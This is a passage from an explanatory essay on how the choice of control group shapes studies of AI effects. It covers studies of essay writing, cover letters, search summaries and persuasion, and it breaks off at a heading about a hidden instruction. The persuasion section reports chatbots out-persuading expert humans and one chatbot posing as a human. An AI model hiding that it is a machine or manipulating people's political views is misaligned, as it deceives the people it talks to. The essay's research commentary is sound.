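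The ChatGPT group did worse at quoting their essays than the Google and unaided groups, which did not detectably differ from each other. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, see this as a problem for the idea that people build up more "cognitive debt" the more of a task they hand over, because the Google group also relied on a tool and showed no impairment. With 18 people per group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the Google and unaided groups. Another possible explanation is that people in both groups could quote their sentences because they had composed them themselves. Likewise, someone who feels little ownership of an essay that ChatGPT largely wrote may be judging their own contribution accurately.

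None of these comparisons measures writing skill. Brain activity is likely to be lower while a tool does part of the work, whether or not the person later writes worse without it, and the tool users wrote without their tool only in the fourth session.

### What the switch could not separate

Eighteen people came back for that session, and each wrote about a topic they had already covered. The former ChatGPT users now wrote without tools, while the people who had started without tools used ChatGPT. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, connectivity rose in the former ChatGPT users, but not to the level of the people who had worked without tools from the start. This is the study's main evidence that ChatGPT still affects people after they stop using it.

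A hypothetical example shows why this comparison is weak evidence. Suppose ChatGPT has no lasting effect, and someone writing unaided for the first time in the study, on a new topic, scores 100 on an index of connectivity. Each earlier unaided essay adds 10 points, because people settle into the task, and a familiar topic subtracts 5. The group without tools will score 120 in the third session, after two unaided essays. The former ChatGPT users, who first write unaided in the fourth session and on a familiar topic, will score 95. Practice accounts for 20 points of the 25-point gap and the topic for the other 5, but the gap could be mistaken for damage from ChatGPT.

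Stanković and colleagues suggest adding groups that keep the same tool and write about a familiar topic. In the example, people who wrote all four essays unaided would score 125 in the last session. Comparing them with the former ChatGPT users would remove the effect of the topic and leave a 30-point gap, all of it due to practice. To find out whether ChatGPT did harm or just replaced practice, the researchers would also need a group that wrote nothing in the first three sessions.

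The people who switched the other way make the result even harder to interpret. Their connectivity rose when they got ChatGPT, although ChatGPT users had shown the least connectivity in the earlier sessions. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that this was the opposite of what one might expect. He also pointed out that rewriting an essay on an old topic may use different mental resources from writing a new one. If connectivity rose whichever way people switched, the cause could be the change of tool or the repeated topic rather than anything specific to ChatGPT.

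Stanković and colleagues also raise several statistical objections. They calculate that the design needed about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a stricter standard than the usual 80%, but the study had only a third as many people, and far fewer in the last session. The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the study's paper doesn't make clear how it corrected for this. Without correction, 1,000 tests of effects that don't exist would produce about 50 "significant" results at the usual 5% threshold.

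The paper also counts a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few such connections doesn't necessarily have weak connectivity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the group without tools. The reporting has errors too. One part of the paper reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately in the last session than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, and another part reports the reverse.

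Kosmyna had already been more careful than much of the public discussion, telling Scientific American in June 2025 that the study could not show "dumbness in the brain" and did not address long-term use. She also said that more connectivity isn't necessarily good, since it can mean inefficient thinking or overload. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", because lower connectivity would not by itself be underperformance.

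### Cover letters after practice with AI, alone, or not at all

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, tested writing skill directly and included a group that didn't practice. They recruited participants online and taught them five principles of professional writing: use fewer words, make reading easy, make navigation easy, format sensibly, and make it easy to respond. In the first experiment, 731 people practiced by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applies these principles, 752 rewrote it alone, and 755 skipped practice. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled.

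GPT-4o graded the letters on each principle from 0 to 10. People who had practiced with AI averaged 5.01, those who had practiced alone 4.53, and those who hadn't practiced 4.41. A day later, 87% of them took another unaided test, and the gaps were about as large. Most of the 150 people the team asked to predict the result expected practicing alone to teach more than practicing with AI.

Two further experiments added other baselines. The table gives the lead of people who practiced with AI, in standard deviations, on the unaided test.

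| What the comparison group did | People in the experiment | Lead of the AI group | Lead a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 2,238 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Practice alone | 2,238 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Practice alone, repeated | 2,003 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Looked at a letter that AI had rewritten | 2,003 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Revised with Google | 2,997 | 0.46 | Not tested |
| Revised with a professional editor's feedback | 2,997 | 0.20 | Not tested |

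Practice without AI is a stricter baseline than no practice. People who don't practice have neither the AI nor the time spent rewriting a letter, so comparing AI users with them attributes the effects of both to AI. Of the AI group's 0.47 lead over people who didn't practice, 0.09 comes from practicing at all, though that difference could be due to chance, and 0.38 comes from having AI during practice.

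The choice of baseline made little difference here because practicing alone barely helped. It could matter much more for a skill like fractions. If practice alone raised scores by 0.40 and practice with AI raised them by 0.20, the AI group would score 0.20 higher than people who hadn't practiced but 0.20 lower than people who had practiced alone. Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments had no group without practice, so they can't rule out this pattern.

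A strict baseline can still be weak. In the first experiment, people who practiced alone spent about four minutes on one letter, without seeing a good version of it. They also had some help from AI, because GPT-4o gave everyone who practiced a suggestion for improving their letter. A term of writing with comments from a teacher would be a much stronger baseline.

The experiment with editors came closer to that. All participants first rewrote a letter on their own. The next day they revised it with the AI tool, with Google, or with comments and a rewritten version from one of 49 editors, who had 25 years of experience on average. The AI group's later letters scored 0.20 standard deviations above those of the editors' group. But when other participants read pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview, they picked applicants from these two groups equally often, 51%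 of the time, and applicants from the Google group 47% of the time.

The advantage over editors therefore depends on the grading. GPT-4o graded letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applies, and an editor may improve a letter in ways those principles don't cover. The choice of grader also matters in the first experiment, where the AI group's lead over practice alone falls from 0.38 to 0.28 when Anthropic's Claude grades the letters. But bias doesn't explain the whole lead, because GPT-4o agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, and the people choosing whom to interview preferred the AI group's letters to those from the group that practiced alone.

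The AI group learned a fairly narrow set of skills. Based on the published averages for each principle, formatting accounts for 46% of the group's lead over practice alone, and easy navigation for another 26%. People can learn to use bold type and a clear layout from a single good example. This fits the third experiment, in which participants who only looked at an AI-rewritten letter did as well afterwards as those who had practiced with the tool, and needed over two minutes less.

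So the benefit came from seeing an example, and using AI was one way to get one. A teacher could have printed the same letter and handed it out. People with Google had to search for examples, and they would not have found a better version of the letter in front of them. Comparing AI users with a group shown an equally good rewrite by a person would show whether AI adds anything besides speed and low cost. Lira and colleagues doubt that the result extends to mathematics or programming, where a finished answer often doesn't show how somebody reached it.

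### A business case with ChatGPT

In the first cover-letter experiment, people who had the AI tool were 1.01 standard deviations ahead while using it and 0.38 ahead once they no longer had it. Many writing studies measure only the effect during use. One of the largest, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), was an experiment with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan in November 2025.

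The students had to recommend, in about 180 words, how the university could get alumni to notice and buy its merchandise. The team randomly assigned 13 whole classes to four conditions:

| Condition | Students |
|---|---|
| Neither ChatGPT nor training | 249 |
| Training in causal reasoning | 256 |
| ChatGPT | 197 |
| Both | 351 |

The training was a short game of 12 questions with explanations, which taught students to say why a plan should work and when it would fail. Other students played a version without explanations. Master's students then graded the recommendations from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each writer was in.

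Students with neither ChatGPT nor training averaged a grade of 2.24. ChatGPT raised the grade by 0.83 points (0.86 after adjusting for differences between the groups), or about one standard deviation. Training did not raise it. But trained students gave more reasons why their ideas would work and more conditions under which they might not, and their ideas differed more from those of other students. The grading guide didn't reward any of this, and unusual answers tended to get lower grades. A guide that rewarded these qualities would have favored the training.

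Assigning whole classes limits spillover, but it leaves only three or four classes in each condition. The analysis splits each class by students' native language and type of high school, then calculates standard errors as if the resulting 50 groups were independent. Students in the same class still shared a room, a time and a condition, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The effect of ChatGPT is large enough that it would probably remain after accounting for this, but smaller effects, such as those of combining ChatGPT with training, are less certain.

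Nobody took an unaided test afterwards, and Asirvatham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the students with ChatGPT had learned something or had "procured" better output "without acquiring anything". The size of the gain doesn't help to answer this. The cover-letter writers kept part of an assisted gain of about the same size, while Liu and colleagues' participants ended up behind people who had worked alone. A second business case a week later, without ChatGPT, would have helped show whether the students had learned anything.

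The team also concludes that people keep using a trained skill when AI is available, because trained students who had ChatGPT still produced varied ideas. That claim needs more support. The students had finished the training only minutes earlier, and the instructions just before the task reminded them to use what they had learned. The team also didn't track how the students worked. A student could have passed the reminder on to ChatGPT, which could then have supplied some of the reasons and conditions.

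OpenAI, whose product the experiment tested, was closely involved. Of the 12 authors, two work at the company, one did her part while employed there, and one was its paid contractor. The team registered its plan in advance and used independent graders. These safeguards limit how much a company could influence the numbers, but not what it chooses to measure or how it describes the result. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) is subtitled "What students gain from ChatGPT and critical-thinking training". It says that students weren't simply handing the assignment to ChatGPT, but the experiment provides little evidence on this point. OpenAI does acknowledge that once AI can produce polished work, a school can learn less from the final answer about what a student understands. Grades in writing-heavy university courses have the same weakness.

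### Text from before ChatGPT

Experiments like these last a few hours or, at most, a few months. Researchers can use older text as the baseline to see how writing has changed across a whole profession. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

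For each word, they take the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022 and extend the line to 2024. If $p$ is the observed share and the word was becoming more common, the projected share is:

$$q_{2024} = p_{2022} + 2\,(p_{2022} - p_{2021})$$

The excess is $p_{2024} - q_{2024}$. Suppose a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021, 1.2% in 2022 and 4.0% in 2024. The projection for 2024 is 1.6%, so the excess is 2.4 percentage points. Subtracting the 2022 figure instead would give 2.8 points and count growth that was already under way as an effect of AI.

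The projection works for a word that was rising steadily, but it is too low for one whose rise was speeding up. If the yearly increase had been doubling, from 0.2 points to 0.4 and then 0.8, the word would have reached 2.4% by 2024 without any AI, and the true excess would be 1.6 points. Two years of data aren't enough to tell a steady rise from an accelerating one. The projection also magnifies errors in the yearly figures, because it equals $3p_{2022} - 2p_{2021}$. If a passing fashion raised the 2022 figure by 0.1 points, the projection would be 0.3 points too high.

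Such problems hardly matter for the most striking words, such as "delves", which appeared about 28 times as often in 2024 as projected. Kobak and colleagues also applied the method to earlier years, which shows how vocabulary ordinarily changes. The pandemic produced a surge too, but mostly in words for new subject matter, such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown". The surge in 2024 consisted mainly of verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper about anything, which a new way of writing can explain but a new disease can't.

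From groups of such words, the team estimates that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. This is a lower bound because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of these words. Suppose 30% of abstracts would normally contain one of them, but 42% actually do, an excess of 12 points. If 30% of the edited abstracts would have contained such a word anyway, and AI adds one to only 60% of the rest, it must have edited about 29% of all abstracts to produce that excess.

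That reasoning assumes that the surplus words all came directly from AI. A scientist who has read "delves" in dozens of recent abstracts may start using it unprompted, and the method would count that scientist's abstract as AI-processed. Researchers can't separate this spillover from direct use in written text. They can separate the two better in speech, because people don't usually recite a chatbot's words in conversation.

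*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, first released in 2024 by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, looked for such changes in speech. The expanded version covers about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. It found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after ChatGPT's release. Talks may follow a script that AI helped to write, so the conversational podcasts are the stronger evidence.

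Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied 22.1 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts. They added a second baseline by comparing words associated with AI with synonyms that AI doesn't use especially often. The AI-associated words became moderately more common after 2022, while the synonyms showed no overall shift. This design resembles difference-in-differences, with words in place of people. It helps avoid mistaking a change that would affect both kinds of word, such as podcasts becoming more formal, for an effect of AI.

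However, AI could also affect how often people use the synonyms. If speakers say "delve" ten more times per million words and "explore" ten fewer times because one has replaced the other, subtracting the two changes gives 20, twice the real increase. Use of the synonyms didn't clearly fall, which suggests that this wasn't a large problem. Anderson and colleagues still leave open whether AI caused the rise or whether the words were spreading anyway, perhaps for the same reasons that made them common in the models' training.

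The words that suggest AI use also keep changing. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became less common in the abstracts of new scientific preprints soon after people began pointing it out as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024, while "significant", which ChatGPT also favors, kept rising. Authors may have deleted the suspicious words, or newer models may have used them less. A researcher who tracked only "delve" would have concluded that scientists were giving up AI. The older baseline also becomes less reliable with time. Extending the 2021–2022 trend to 2026 adds four years of growth instead of two, so the same 0.1-point error in the 2022 figure becomes an error of 0.5 points.

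Even a perfect count of words would be a poor measure of reasoning. A scientist who works out an argument alone and has a chatbot polish the English will leave many telltale words, while one who takes the whole argument from a chatbot and rewrites it by hand may leave none. In speech, a podcast host can pick up "delve" the way people pick up slang, without thinking any differently, and a recording doesn't show whether the host uses AI or only listens to people who do. To detect a change in reasoning, researchers would have to grade the arguments in text that people wrote without AI, both before and after chatbots arrived. Handwritten exam essays might work, if universities have kept them.

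## Search experiments when ordinary search already contains AI

The meaning of "ordinary web search" has changed in the past few years. In 2023, a control group using Google got a list of links. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini model that usually appear above the links. If a researcher now tells the control group to use Google as usual, both groups may be using AI.

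Control groups that use ordinary search get different amounts of AI depending on the date and what people search for. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found AI summaries on about 18% of the Google searches made by a panel of users. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*, dates those searches to March 2025. In January and February 2026, a different group of Americans got summaries on about 42% of their searches, and a study that used a fixed list of queries found them on 67%. These samples differ too much to measure the growth precisely.

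Suppose people who learn about a topic only from links score 60 on a test, and those who learn only from a chatbot score 50. Suppose also that Google users' scores move toward the chatbot score in proportion to the share of their searches that return an AI summary. Google users with summaries on 18% of their searches would then score about 58, and those with summaries on 42% would score about 56. The chatbot's disadvantage relative to search would shrink from 10 points to about 8 and then about 6, even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

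### Hiding the summaries for two weeks

In the panel study, users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study makes no causal claim, because the two kinds of page answer different questions. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains that Google's systems show a summary where they judge that it adds something and have high confidence in its quality. People may click less on those questions even without a summary.

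Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to compare Google search with and without AI Overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had Google as their main search engine. For two weeks, the extension recorded their searches and clicks. For 374 randomly chosen participants, it also removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as normal, and the remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

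Here the control group has AI and the treatment takes it away, which reverses the usual design. The extension also recorded when a summary would have appeared for someone who couldn't see it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the two groups using only searches that triggered a summary.

The latest figures come from a June 2026 revision, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. When a summary appeared, it reduced clicks to outside websites, excluding advertisements, by 39.8% and increased the number of searches without any such click by 34.5%. The April draft gave 38% and 33%. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, people made 0.37 outside clicks per search with the summary and 0.62 without it. With the summary, 73% of searches led to no click, compared with 54% without it. In the revision, 41% of searches triggered a summary, one percentage point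 lower than in the draft.

The same result looks bigger or smaller depending on which condition is the baseline. For searches that trigger a summary, showing it cut clicks by about 40% or, equivalently, hiding it raised clicks by about two thirds. In the April draft, the reduction across all searches, including those that triggered no summary, was 19%, from 0.64 clicks per search without summaries to 0.52 with them. A publisher worried about its total traffic needs the 19% figure, which will grow if Google shows summaries more often, even if each summary's effect stays the same.

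The draft also shows that simply comparing pages with and without a summary would have been fairly accurate, though nobody could have known this without the experiment. Among people who saw Google as normal, searches with a summary averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63, a gap of 0.25. The randomized estimate is 0.24, so selection had very little effect on the result for clicks. For the share of searches that ended without a click, the simple comparison gives a gap of 22 percentage points, against 18 in the randomized one. Part of this difference arises because searches that trigger a summary more often end without a click even when the summary is hidden.

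Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. In the draft, hiding those summaries raised clicks per search from 0.32 to 0.60, while hiding summaries lower down left clicks at about 0.68. Moving a summary down might not restore the clicks, because Google chooses the position and may put summaries lower on questions that people want to explore for themselves.

### Whether people noticed, and what they thought

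Searches that triggered no summary provide a check on the method. The extension had nothing to remove from those pages, so the two groups should have behaved alike. They nearly did, with 0.63 clicks per search in the control group and 0.66 in the group with summaries hidden. A large gap would have suggested that the groups differed from the start or that the extension was changing something else. Removing summaries didn't detectably change how often people searched.

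People who realized what the experiment was about might have clicked more to please the researchers. In a survey at the end, over 95% of each group said they had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen read the unsure participants' comments and found that none had guessed correctly. PPC Land reports that pages also loaded almost equally fast, in 2.02 seconds when summaries were hidden and 1.97 seconds when they weren't.

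The same survey asked about satisfaction with Google, the quality of information and how easy it was to find. Both groups rated all three about 4 out of 5 on average, with no meaningful difference. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries divert traffic from publishers without measurably improving the search experience.

That is a reasonable reading, but the questions were broad. People rated Google as a whole after two weeks in which most of their searches had triggered no summary, and saving 20 seconds on some of the others might not change anyone's rating. They also didn't notice that the summaries were gone, so they couldn't take that into account.

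The main outcomes that Agarwal and Sen preregistered in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) were clicks, scrolling, and time spent on the search page and the pages people opened. These measure behavior rather than knowledge. Someone who doesn't click may have gotten the right answer from a summary, believed a wrong one, or given up. In the revised paper, people who clicked stayed about as long on the websites they reached, and returned to Google about as often, whether summaries were visible or hidden. This is evidence against the idea that summaries mainly eliminate pointless visits, but it can't show what anyone learned from the summaries.

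### The people who escaped from AI Mode

The change was much more obvious for the group sent to AI Mode. Every Google search opened a conversation with Gemini instead of the usual results page, and many people removed the extension before the two weeks were over. Others installed extensions that add a short code to each search to force Google to return plain web results. Agarwal and Sen counted these participants as having dropped out from the first such search.

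Many developers refused to join METR's second coding trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Here, people dropped out because they were getting more AI than they wanted. In both cases, the people who remained differ from those who refused or dropped out.

People who stayed in AI Mode made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. Some of this difference could come from selection. Suppose half of all people normally make 0.7 clicks per search and the other half 0.3, and AI Mode changes nobody's clicking. If half of the frequent clickers quit AI Mode because they miss their links, the average among those who remain is 0.43 instead of 0.50. AI Mode would appear to have reduced clicks by 13%.

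Searches are also harder to count because one conversation can contain several questions. Agarwal and Sen counted each conversation as a single search and credited it with all the clicks that followed, which tends to overstate clicks per search. The two errors bias the results in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the team calls the AI Mode results exploratory.

People who stayed in AI Mode rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than the control group. Those who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, so the average rating among everyone assigned to it might have been even lower. The drop also suggests that the survey could detect a big change in experience, which makes the lack of difference between the other two groups a little more informative.

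### Advice based on links or on a summary

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, that compared learning from a chatbot's summary with learning from web links. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for an imaginary friend.

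The conclusion that summaries lead to shallower knowledge rests on several kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | Result for people who used summaries |
|---|---|
| What they reported | They had learned fewer new things and felt less ownership of their advice |
| How long they took | They spent less time learning and less time writing |
| What they wrote | Their advice was shorter and more like other people's |
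| What readers thought | Readers were less likely to adopt their advice |

None of these measures is a test with right and wrong answers, and the self-reports are the weakest evidence. Someone who has opened six websites may feel better informed than someone who has read one tidy paragraph, whether or not they know more. The written advice doesn't depend on that feeling, but it can reflect effort as well as knowledge. Hedrih notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people who found the search effortless may have put less effort into writing.

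The difference in time spent also matters, since people with links may have learned more in total but less per minute. Contractor and Reyes avoided this problem at Middlebury College by giving both groups the same time limit.

The difference in advice could have arisen because Google and ChatGPT provided different information. In their second experiment, with 1,979 people, Melumad and Yun allowed everyone a single query and then showed them all the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. People who saw links still gave richer advice, so the format must have contributed to the difference.

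Holding the facts equal removes any difference in the quality of the material each tool finds, which would matter to people outside the experiment. Suppose reading through links raises a learner's score by 10 points, but ChatGPT finds better material, which raises it by 15. The experiment with equal facts would favor links by 10 points, while someone choosing between the real products would score 5 points higher with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT found worse material, the experiment would understate Google's advantage.

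The third experiment kept the platform the same by comparing Google's links with Google's AI Overview for advice on living more healthily, and it showed a similar pattern. But real Google users who get a summary also get the links, and in Agarwal and Sen's data about 27% of searches with a summary still led to an outside click. Ordinary search therefore now lies somewhere between having only a summary and having only links. Melumad and Yun also found that people reported shallower knowledge from a chatbot's summary even when it came with live web links, so providing links isn't enough to remove the difference.

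### Eight days with ChatGPT or Google

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) tested 80 people, randomly assigning 40 to ChatGPT and 40 to Google. They asked both groups to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. The Google group was supposed to see only links, so they told its members to add "-ai" to every query, which removes the AI Overview.

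This is free and needs no special software, but someone has to remember it every time. It also reminds people of what they are going without, which Agarwal and Sen's extension did not. The instruction covered only Google searches, and participants were free to use other tools for their everyday questions. Leakage could also happen in the other direction, as when one ChatGPT user who couldn't find realistic nutrition labels planned to look for some on Google.

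On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 points out of 17 and the Google group averaged 12.86. Mittal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.069 for a difference in Google's favor only. If the groups did not truly differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 14% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from a small advantage for ChatGPT to an advantage of nearly 3 points for Google.

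Dropout is a bigger problem than chance. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group finished, compared with 21 of the 40 in the Google group. Some gave up, and the researchers removed others for poor entries in their required daily diaries. Among those who finished, 57% of the ChatGPT group had a university or graduate degree, compared with 76% of the Google group. Better-educated people may learn more from eight days of reading, whichever tool they use. The two groups scored similarly on a pretest, but it had only three questions.

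The most striking result came from a question about reading a nutrition label. Before the eight days, 64% of the ChatGPT group and 62% of the Google group answered it correctly. Afterwards, 57% and 95% did. ChatGPT users complained in their diaries that they hadn't seen real labels, which Google users could easily find, so the cause may have been a lack of pictures rather than less thinking. The team tested nine multiple-choice questions separately and found a significant difference on two. Nine tests at the usual 5% threshold have roughly a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive, and the team calls this analysis exploratory.

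In their diaries, Google users also mentioned browsing without a specific question in 44% of entries and checking information against another source in 19%. For ChatGPT users, the figures were 9% and 3%. These habits could plausibly explain a difference in learning, but Mittal and colleagues do not claim that they do.

### Links only, search as it is now, or no search

The invented test scores from earlier can show what each control group is useful for. Suppose people who look nothing up score 40 and chatbot users score 50, as before.

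| Control group | Its score | Chatbot users' lead |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 40 | +10 |
| Search as it is now, with summaries on 42% of queries | 56 | −6 |
| Links only | 60 | −10 |

A group without search is the right baseline when people would otherwise have to rely on memory. An examiner deciding whether to allow chatbots in a closed-book exam would want to know the 10-point gain. That gain is weak evidence about chatbots in particular, since a list of links would have raised scores by 20 points.

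Current search is a suitable baseline for a student deciding whether to open ChatGPT or Google, or a school deciding whether to pay for a chatbot when its pupils already have Google. They can't choose the Google of 2023 unless they keep switching off the summaries. But the result goes out of date as search changes. If Google started showing summaries on 60% of queries, this control group would score 54 and the chatbot's disadvantage would fall to 4 points. A study with this baseline should report its dates and how many of the control group's searches contained a summary. An extension like Agarwal and Sen's can record this without hiding the summaries.

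Links only is the best baseline for finding out what AI adds to search or takes away from it. It would suit a school that can block AI summaries on its own computers, or a regulator deciding whether Google should have to offer a version without them. The regulator would measure the change from links only to search as it is now, which is a loss of 4 points in the example, and wouldn't need to consider chatbots. Kosmyna and colleagues' essay experiment and Mittal and colleagues' field experiment both used a version of this baseline, so neither shows how ChatGPT compares with the Google that most people use.

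### Why two weeks without summaries can't show the effect of years with them

AI Overviews had existed for about 20 months when Agarwal and Sen's experiment began, so both groups had probably seen many of them. Any lasting effect on their habits was present in both groups and canceled out of the comparison, so the experiment measured only the effect of removing the summaries.

Suppose that before AI Overviews, people made an average of 0.80 outside clicks per search of the kind that now triggers one. After 20 months, they are less inclined to look further and make 0.62 clicks even when the summary is hidden. When it is shown, they make 0.37. The experiment would measure a loss of 0.25 clicks, but the full loss since before AI Overviews is 0.43. A knowledge test at the end of the two weeks would have the same limitation. If months of reading summaries had made people worse at comparing sources,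 both groups would have started the experiment with that weakness, and two weeks without summaries might be too short to recover.

Participants could also still see summaries on their phones, since the extension worked only in desktop Chrome. Hiding summaries on one person's screen also doesn't restore websites that have closed or cut staff because fewer people visit. If summaries have had that effect, it is a spillover that makes the web worse for both groups, so this experiment would miss it, as would a longer one of the same kind.

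Countries got AI search summaries at different times, which lets researchers study the effects over a longer period. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares traffic to the English Wikipedia with traffic to the German and French editions, whose readers are mostly in European markets where AI Overviews were not yet part of ordinary search. This difference-in-differences design can detect changes in habits that build up over the period it covers. But Agarwal and Sen point out that some other event in the same period could have affected the editions differently. The German and French editions also stop being a baseline without AI once their readers get the summaries too.

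## Effects on beliefs compared with silence, text or a human persuader

People who never discuss immigration with a chatbot still hear about it from the news, their friends and political campaigns. Talking to a chatbot may replace some of that persuasion or add to it. Researchers studying beliefs therefore have to decide how much ordinary persuasion the control group gets, and in many experiments it gets none.

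### What four control groups isolate

Suppose researchers ask people to rate their support for a new tax from 0 to 100, and people average 62 after talking to a chatbot that argues for it. The number is invented, but researchers could plausibly compare such an average with one from a control group that hears nothing, reads a text or talks to a human persuader.

| What the control group does | Its average | Lead of the chatbot group |
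|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | +12 |
| Chats with AI about something unrelated | 51 | +11 |
| Reads a fixed text with the same information | 57 | +5 |
| Talks to a human persuader | 58 | +4 |

The 12-point lead over people who did nothing includes any effect of chatting itself, such as a better mood. Giving the control group an unrelated chat removes that part. It doesn't remove the effect of participants wanting to please the researchers, because someone who has just read ten messages in favor of a tax can guess what result the researchers hope to find.

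A fixed text holds the information constant, so the remaining 5 points come from the conversation, in which the chatbot can answer objections. Comparing AI with a human persuader shows which is more persuasive but not why, because the two may differ in what they say, how fast they say it, and whether the listener thinks a machine is talking.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies that isolate the effect of believing one is talking to AI. All participants got replies from a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. An immigration experiment described in PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* also included a chatbot that posed as a human and one that identified itself as AI. But its human persuader was a teacher in a three-minute video, so comparing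 her with either chatbot changes both the speaker and the medium.

### Debaters, canvassers and a chat about something else

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used both an unrelated chat and several kinds of human persuader as baselines in the same experiments. They collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to a persuasive AI, a human persuader, or ChatGPT on a non-political subject, and didn't tell them whether their partner was human.

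| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect compared with an unrelated chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Adding the two effects in any row gives AI's effect compared with an unrelated chat, which is nearly 13 points. The debaters achieved almost two thirds of that. The 13-point effect is the relevant one for a campaign that would otherwise leave these people alone, while a campaign that could hire champion debaters would look at the 4.6-point gap between them and AI.

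The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and the best four won prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of them with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

But the rules of the chat favored AI. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Human persuaders also couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. This kept them from using AI, but a real campaign worker could paste in a prepared answer. The comparison therefore measures AI against people typing from scratch, and we can infer little from it about conversations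 on a doorstep.

Limiting AI's messages also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains much of AI's advantage. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations about conspiracy theories, partly supports this. Telling the AI to persuade without facts weakened its effect, but telling it to give facts without trying to persuade did not detectably weaken it. Halving the length of the conversation, which cut the number of claims by about a third, did not detectably weaken the effect either. This doesn't rule out that the number of claims matters, because the cut was much smaller than the one from 37 to 12. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis, losing a third of them would reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points, which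 a study of that size could easily miss.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence, while canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence, because the data are consistent with a canvasser effect anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

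The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. Among those who re-rated their attitudes, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. Participants had gone back to their usual news and arguments in the meantime, so the follow-up doesn't show whether they forgot what they had heard or heard more convincing arguments afterward.

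### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

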